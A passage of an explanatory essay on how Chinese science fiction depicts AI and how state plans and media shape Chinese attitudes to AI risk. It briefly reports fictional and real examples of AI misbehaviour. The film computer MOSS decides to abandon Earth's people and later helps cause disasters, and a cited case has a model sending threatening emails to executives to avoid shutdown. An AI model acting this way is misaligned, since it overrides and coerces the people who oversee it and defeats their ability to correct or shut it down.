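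Other Chinese writers are darker. Han Song's "Regenerated Bricks" (2010) is a response to the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which killed nearly 70,000 people. In the story, builders recycle the ruins, along with the human remains in them, into artificially intelligent bricks. The bricks help humanity settle other planets, but the whispers and weeping of the dead never stop. *Artificial Gods*, an anthology published around 2020, has 14 stories about humans and AI. According to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, the AI in them ranges from "a powerful destroyer" to "an innocent creature".

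Chinese science fiction also has hopeful stories, which may be more common than readers outside China realize. The SF Encyclopedia warns that foreign critics prefer Chinese books that have angered the authorities. Few people abroad know Ye Yonglie's detective stories, which supported the Communist Party and sold in the millions as comic books. According to a 2025 Global Times headline, Liu Cixin thinks Chinese science fiction often imagines brighter futures than foreign science fiction does. But Sanfeng chose a Japanese book, Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis*, as his example of humans and AI living well together.

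### The dark forest

Liu Cixin, who worked as a computer engineer at a power station, is by far the best-known Chinese science fiction writer. *Science Fiction World* began serialising *The Three-Body Problem*, the first novel in his Three-Body trilogy, in 2006. The novel's English translation won the Hugo Award, a leading international prize for science fiction, in 2015.

The story begins in the Cultural Revolution, when Red Guards persecute an astrophysicist. His daughter, Ye Wenjie, loses all faith in human morality. Years later she receives a signal from an alien civilisation, the Trisolarans, and invites them to Earth. Their planet has three suns, whose irregular movements make it almost uninhabitable, so they send a fleet to take ours.

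In the second book, *The Dark Forest* (2008), a sociologist named Luo Ji works out why the universe seems so silent:

1. Every civilisation's first need is to survive.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they are potential rivals.
3. Two civilisations that are light years apart can't be sure of each other's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, neither knows whether the other believes it. Liu calls this a "chain of suspicion".
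4. A weak civilisation isn't safe to ignore, because its technology could suddenly leap ahead.
5. The safest policy is therefore to hide, and to destroy any civilisation that gives away its position.

Luo compares the universe to a dark forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter trying not to make a sound. He then uses this idea to stop the invasion, by threatening to broadcast the position of the Trisolarans' planet to other civilisations.

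The conclusion depends on some strong assumptions, such as that an attacker can strike without revealing its position and can be confident of destroying its target completely. Liu has also distanced himself from the conclusion, saying in People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026) that the darker themes were originally devices to hold readers' attention and that he might now hesitate to include them.

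The dark forest argument concerns danger from alien civilisations, not AI. Readers could apply parts of it to AI, since people may not be able to verify an advanced AI's goals, and its abilities could grow suddenly. The comparison is imperfect because people build AI and can study it before they rely on it. But anyone who found the comparison convincing would have more reason to fear AI, so the argument can't easily explain why Chinese people worry less about AI.

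### AI in Liu's own fiction

AI has a small part in most of Liu's best-known work. The closest thing to it in the first Three-Body novel is the sophon, a frightening computer that works for the alien Trisolarans. *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), a column by the Chinese investment firm 纪源资本, explains the sophon in detail. The Trisolarans unfold a single proton into two dimensions, etch circuits onto it and fold it up again into a computer smaller than an atom. They send it to Earth to spy on people and ruin particle physics experiments, so that human science can't catch up before their fleet arrives. In the third novel, sophons control a humanlike robot that serves as the aliens' ambassador.

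Liu's first novel, *China 2185*, is much closer to current worries about AI. Mingwei Song says Liu began it in February 1989, while the University of Zurich's *A translation of the prologue from „China 2185“ by Liu Cixin* (2019) gives 1985 as the start. In both accounts, he wrote it before soldiers crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989.

The novel opens with a young engineer crossing the square at night to scan the dead brain of Mao Zedong. He brings Mao and five other dead men back as digital minds. One of them, an ordinary old man, copies himself millions of times and founds a republic in cyberspace that paralyses the real-world government. The republic lasts two hours in reality but 850 years for its citizens, who live almost four million times faster than the people trying to stop them. The government finally wins by shutting down the entire internet.

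These minds are copies of people rather than designed machines, but the novel is still about humans losing control. Software multiplies and acts far too quickly for the authorities to respond, and their only way to stop it is crude and destructive. *China 2185* can't have influenced many people directly, however, because it has circulated online but has never been published as a book.

### MOSS and the Wandering Earth films

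MOSS, the computer in the Wandering Earth films, has probably reached far more people than any AI in Liu's books. In the first film, from 2019, the sun is about to destroy the solar system, and people have fitted the Earth with giant engines to push it to another star. When Jupiter's gravity threatens to pull the Earth in, MOSS, which runs the space station guiding it, calculates that the rational choice is to abandon everyone on Earth and save the station, which carries human embryos to start again elsewhere. An astronaut destroys MOSS and sacrifices himself and the station to save the Earth.

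MOSS is trying to preserve humanity and doesn't hate people, but it gives no special weight to those alive now. Fei Dao, a science fiction writer who teaches at Tsinghua University, used MOSS at the 2020 seminar to ask how an AI would understand the values that humans teach it. He thought trust between humans and AI could be extremely difficult if their values differed that much. The second film, a prequel released in 2023, reveals that MOSS helped cause the disasters that humanity has been struggling to survive.

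The filmmakers invented MOSS. Liu's novella, published in 2000, has the moving Earth and the dying sun but no such computer. Its main conflict is between people. A crowd that no longer believes the sun will explode overthrows the government and freezes the government's last defenders to death. The sun explodes shortly afterwards. The films are therefore evidence of what Chinese audiences have watched, not of Liu's own views on AI.

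### What Liu has said about AI

Liu has become more willing to say that AI could surpass people. In a live-streamed interview on 31 May 2023, he said that ChatGPT would affect society but would not lead to AI ruling humans the way it does in science fiction. Qu reported this in *Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, author of The Three-Body Problem, uses ChatGPT*, for the South China Morning Post, a commercially owned Hong Kong newspaper. Liu was talking about one chatbot, so the remark doesn't contradict his later remarks about more advanced AI.

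Most of his later remarks appeared in state media. In April 2024, *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity’s future with AI* (Global Times, 2024) reported his view that AI would replace human workers in many fields and might eventually match or surpass human intelligence. He also called himself a firm optimist about humanity's future. That October, *Sci-fi author finds productive forces a 'shocking leap'* (Yang and Zhu, 2024), in China Daily, quoted him comparing the present with the time of the Luddites, the British workers who smashed textile machines in the early 19th century. He said that the right choices could bring a new era of "new quality productive forces", a Chinese economic policy term that the interviewer had asked him about.

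Liu is less optimistic about AI's effect on his own profession. In December 2024 he said that writers like him might be the last generation of science fiction authors whose work is certainly human, according to China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025). In March 2025 he told the state broadcaster CCTV that AI could in theory replace science fiction writers in 10 or 20 years. Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025) reported that he added that people in his field should "stop comforting ourselves".

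In an interview that People's Daily published in October 2026, Liu said he had "a strong affection for AI", because humans evolved to survive in the wilderness and will never spread through the universe with their present abilities. He thought AI might do so, and that this future would be meaningful even if it did not belong to humans. He also expected people to have ways of limiting harm from AI, and thought they might merge with it rather than compete with it.

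Liu's optimism is therefore unusual. He can accept a future that no longer belongs to humans, which others might call an existential catastrophe, because he cares about civilisation continuing in some form. A pollster who asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks would probably count him as an optimist, even though he takes the possibility of losing control of AI seriously.

In the same interview, Liu also warns that if AI greatly surpasses humans while they stay as they are, it will itself have become an "alien", and humanity will first have to face the question of its own survival. The warning appears in the full Chinese version, Chen Yuanyuan's *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (2026), but the English version in People's Daily omits it, along with several other answers. Chen (2026) did report it in English for Global Times, in *AI points to the future of Earth’s civilization*. State media chose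 hopeful headlines for Liu's views but did not hide his worries from Chinese readers.

### Official support since 2020

The Chinese government now promotes the genre it once curbed. In 2020 the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology published ten points on developing science fiction films. The two bodies wanted films to express Chinese values, spread scientific ideas and draw on Chinese innovation. They also called for Chinese studios to rely less on foreign special effects, and for closer scrutiny of how companies make and distribute digital content. The SF Encyclopedia suggests that the document may have protected the genre from another backlash like the one in 1983, by presenting it as useful to society. It also says that the planned oversight council, with more than a dozen organisations and ministries, will probably hinder new ideas.

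Official support and writers' own caution could both make fiction about AI more cheerful. Many writers are poorly paid, and the SF Encyclopedia says that some understandably avoid dystopian themes. Authorities rarely need to punish anyone, because they can block a book's publication in mainland China. Han Song, for example, works as a journalist for the state, but much of his fiction remains unavailable there.

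This control has limits. The second Wandering Earth film came out three years after the ten points, and its AI is more sinister than the first film's. Official approval also doesn't protect writers from every critic. AsiaNews (2026) reports that small neo-Maoist groups attack Liu as an elitist and call his books "poisonous weeds", although government institutions celebrate him.

### Whether fiction changes attitudes

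The content of these stories can't show how they affect readers. Yam and colleagues' idea that friendly fictional robots make people more accepting of machines is largely untested. A good test would be to randomly assign Chinese viewers to watch either a Wandering Earth film or a film without AI, and ask them before and after about particular harms, such as unemployment and loss of control. The polls that show the gap between China and the United States don't compare science fiction fans with everyone else.

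The effect may be small, at least from books. China's science fiction industry had revenue of 109 billion yuan in 2024, but only 3.5 billion came from reading, or about 2.5 yuan per person. The writer Baoshu told Global Times that good new books appear every year but often fail to reach people outside a small circle of fans.

Films and television reach more people, but much of what Chinese audiences have seen is foreign. Around 1980, Chinese viewers could watch *Astro Boy*, a Japanese series about a heroic robot, and *Futureworld*, an American film in which a robot-run resort replaces powerful guests with copies. According to Global Times, the science fiction films in Chinese cinemas used to be almost all from Hollywood. Chinese filmgoers therefore saw many of the same stories as Americans, who are now much more worried about AI.

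Real events may also have more influence than fiction. Liu Weijia, the editor of *Artificial Gods*, says many people thought worries about AI were groundless until 2016, when the program AlphaGo began to beat the world's best players at the board game Go. By then Chinese writers had been publishing stories about dangerous AI for decades.

Public attitudes can also influence which fiction succeeds. Liu Cixin told People's Daily that *The Three-Body Problem* was luckiest in its timing. It came out while China's economy was growing fast, and he thinks this growth had made people more interested in distant places and times.

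## State plans and media coverage of AI since 2017

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in all three games of a match in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Go has millions of fans in China and Ke, then 19, was a celebrity, but few people there could watch. Censors blocked Google's online broadcast of the first game and Chinese television ignored it, as Mcdonald (2017) reported in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*.

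China Digital Times, a website that tracks censorship, published what appeared to be the order, which banned live coverage in any form, including text commentary. Nobody could identify the office that wrote it, but journalists told Quartz that they had received similar instructions, and one said his publication could not even mention Google. Fans were angry. "I just lost my chance to witness such a historic moment," one wrote on the social media site Weibo, according to *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017).

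The reason for the ban is still unclear. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking, so officials may not have wanted to give the company publicity. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* suggests they feared a humiliating defeat in a game that China invented. Neither explanation has much to do with hiding the dangers of AI. Newspapers briefly reported Ke's loss, and some Chinese streaming sites recreated the game move by move. Google says 60 million people in China had watched AlphaGo play a South Korean champion online in 2016.

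### The 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017, two months after the match, China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council called AI a "new engine of economic development" and a "new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), and set goals for three dates.

| Year | Main goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
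|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs and lead the world in some areas | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) cites official figures that put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times that year's target and above the target for 2030. Officials may not count the same companies as they did in 2017, but state media have real growth to report.

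The State Council also listed harms that AI might cause, including changes to employment, violations of privacy and problems for social stability. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to retrain people whose simple, repetitive work AI would take over. By 2025 China was to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety. The plan also mentions "robot alienation", a vague term that could cover machines escaping human control, as a problem for countries to study together.

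The plan presents it as a benefit that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which would help the government maintain social stability. Many people would call this surveillance, which was the Beijing students' top worry.

The plan's last passage, on publicity, calls on officials to use old and new media to spread news of progress in AI, and to "let the healthy development of AI become a consensus in all of society". It also calls for "timely public opinion guidance" on any social, theoretical or legal problems that AI causes. "Guidance" is the Communist Party's usual word for steering what the media and internet users say. The government therefore openly set out to win public support for AI, though the plan doesn't show whether it succeeded.

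*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes heavy investment and minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020. Chinese companies' share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The government introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes in 2023. These rules were largely about the party's control of information, and the first set required platforms to promote "positive energy". When officials promise to keep AI under control, they may mean controlling the information it gives people as well as preventing harm.

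### Official media and online debate

Researchers at the universities of Zurich and Mannheim checked whether people outside the state media described AI differently. They collected 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018, published by People's Daily Online and by public accounts on WeChat, where organisations and individuals publish articles for subscribers. The two sets of articles were similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both. Most articles were about AI's economic potential, the tone was strongly positive, and there was little critical debate. The researchers also used software to sort articles into topics by the words they share, and found no prevalent topic about AI's social or ethical effects in People's Daily Online.

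This is weak evidence about what ordinary people think. Companies, news outlets and government bodies run many of the public accounts, and the researchers did not study private chats. Their collection would also lack any article that censors had already deleted.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, found more disagreement because they searched specifically for posts about "AI ethics" or "AI morality". They covered posts up to the end of 2020 on WeChat and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students. After removing duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports, they analysed 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts. These raised a broad range of concerns, and some suggested solutions.

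Researchers in AI ethics and governance wrote 47% of the WeChat articles. Members of the public wrote only 6% of them, compared with 65% on Zhihu. Few authors on either site had disclosed links to the government, though the state pays some people to post comments without disclosing it. WeChat authors cited Asimov's Laws of Robotics more often than any other principles, so science fiction had at least given them a way to talk about the dangers.

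The two studies are compatible, because a few hundred posts about ethics can exist alongside a much larger number of articles about economic growth. Someone who never searched for "AI ethics" might not have seen any of the posts.

Critical posts sometimes have consequences. In 2018 many people on Weibo attacked the AI company Megvii over a video of a system that monitors pupils' faces and emotions in class. The Ministry of Education later said it intended to regulate AI in schools.

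Professional journalists have also investigated AI. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes a study of 23 influential investigations that appeared on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. In the best-known example, People Magazine showed that food delivery riders were risking their lives to meet an algorithm's deadlines because the platforms fined them for being late. The reporter was looking into the riders' high accident rate when she or he discovered the software's role. After the story spread, two major companies promised to change their apps. Other reporters wrote about dating apps that taught users to click on the "right" profiles, and about workplaces where software monitored employees and made decisions about them.

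According to the study, Chinese reporters wrote more about everyday life, while American reporters focused on discrimination by AI. The Chinese investigations were more likely to bring change when they matched what regulators already wanted. They mostly examined companies rather than the state's own surveillance.

Chinese readers can also find warnings about existential risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 pieces from mainland media about four Western essays on advanced AI, including the scenario "AI 2027". The summaries were urgent and credible, but they often left out competition with the United States and the party's control of AI. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, reports that Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, has spoken of "existential risks" from large language models. He gave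 the example of a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. Neither source measures how many people read such warnings.

### The official message in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. Its target is for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices, such as AI phones and connected cars, to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes this as AI penetrating 70% of Chinese society, but the policy doesn't specify what the percentages are a share of.

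AI Plus mentions risks including false output, biased algorithms and models whose workings nobody can inspect. It proposes using AI to assess employment risks and directing innovation towards fields that could create many jobs. Like the 2017 plan, it ends with publicity, calling for more "propaganda and guidance" to "build a broad and cohesive social consensus".

As part of this effort, censors have removed posts about widely discussed crashes involving self-driving cars, according to The New York Times. The newspaper doesn't say how many posts were removed, so the scale of the censorship is unclear. State media have also compared people who worry about taxi drivers' jobs to Luddites. The newspaper notes that China bans independent labour unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West.

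Some parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys and teaching tools because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful. This is the best direct evidence that the official message works, but it comes from a few interviews.

On 17 August 2026, People's Daily printed two matching columns about AI side by side on its front page, in the style of a traditional Chinese couplet. One was about Xi Jinping's wish to develop AI at home in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" way, and the other was about China helping poorer countries. China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, interprets the first as a promise that the leadership will keep people out of danger. Almost the same slogan had already appeared in an account of an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leaders, translated by CSET,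 a research centre at Georgetown University.

In September 2026 the state news agency Xinhua published *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), which suggests that the causes could include practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and "a society accustomed to rapid change". It doesn't mention state media. The item was in English, so it is better evidence of what China tells foreigners than of what people in China hear.

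Xi's warnings became more direct. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he told party leaders that new technology must not "spiral out of control". On 8 July he spoke to scientists about an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from saying that AI "might go wrong" to saying that it "is going wrong".

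Nine days later, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses so that AI is "always under human control". Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) also reported his call for human control. DigiChina's *Forum* says this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular, since his January remarks were about future technologies in general. It cautions that Chinese leaders may not be referring to misaligned AI. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

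Official statements on jobs have also shifted. During the layoffs of the 1990s, officials told workers that the changes were inevitable. On 23 October 2026 the State Council's General Office released guidelines that openly discuss job losses from AI and set out 18 tasks, including an early-warning system for employment risks. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that officials should manage the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in industries that employ many people. The guidelines also encourage companies to warn affected workers before introducing AI on a large scale, and call for full, timely unemployment payments to those who qualify.

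State media still put the good news first. The headline of Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) mentions new jobs before lost ones. But the article also describes the risks, as do Xi's speeches and both national plans. The official message is that AI is dangerous in some ways and that the government is dealing with it. People who accept this could be aware of many risks and still feel fairly safe, as many Chinese survey respondents seem to.

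### Whether coverage changes minds

There is little evidence on whether state plans or media coverage affect public opinion of AI. In November 2017, four months after the government released its plan, researchers surveyed 738 Chinese internet users. They asked respondents how often they followed AI on television, in newspapers, on Weibo and on WeChat, and how beneficial and how risky they thought AI was. The average score was 3.90 out of 5 for benefits and 3.22 for risks.

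People who followed AI more often on television or WeChat saw more benefits in it, while those who followed it more in newspapers saw fewer. Following it on Weibo had no clear link with perceived benefits. Use of any of these four sources was not reliably linked to how risky people thought AI was. If media coverage made people less afraid, those who followed AI news most should have seen less risk. However, people who rarely follow AI news still hear the official message, so a survey like this could miss an effect on the whole population.

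Media use was also only weakly linked to perceived benefits, explaining 3.7% of the variation after the researchers accounted for factors such as age, education and feelings about AI. Television made a difference mainly among people who thought AI had little to do with their own lives. In that group, the benefit score was 3.63 for those who seldom followed AI on television and 3.93 for those who often did. Among people who thought AI affected them personally, the scores were 4.00 and 4.05. Television may therefore have less influence now that so many Chinese people use AI themselves.

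The newspaper result is hard to reconcile with the view that state framing explains Chinese optimism, because the party controls newspapers too. The researchers suggest that newspaper articles are more careful and encourage critical thinking, but they didn't examine what their respondents had read. The survey also can't show whether watching programmes about AI makes people like it, since people who already like AI may choose to watch more of them.

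An experiment can avoid that problem by randomly assigning what people see. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes one from April 2026, in which researchers showed each of 635 Chinese adults an invented Weibo post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", and the post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after reading the post. The description accompanies the raw data and gives no results.

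This design could show whether a warning affects trust differently when it comes from the government rather than an AI company. But every participant read about a risk, so it can't show the effect of years of positive coverage. That would take a test like the one suggested for the Wandering Earth films, with positive news stories in place of the films.

The similarity between People's Daily Online and WeChat does not prove that the state shaped public opinion, because it could have other causes. Technology companies publicise the same products everywhere, and writers on both platforms were watching the same industry grow. Censors can also make WeChat resemble People's Daily by deleting critical posts, without changing what anyone believes. Public opinion can also influence the state, as when complaints about Megvii came before official action on AI in schools.

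Xi's change of tone could provide a better test of whether people take their views from officials. If they do, polls using the same questions before and after July 2026 should show more concern about losing control of AI after that date. Pollsters would have to ask about that risk separately from unemployment, because layoffs could make people more worried whatever Xi says.
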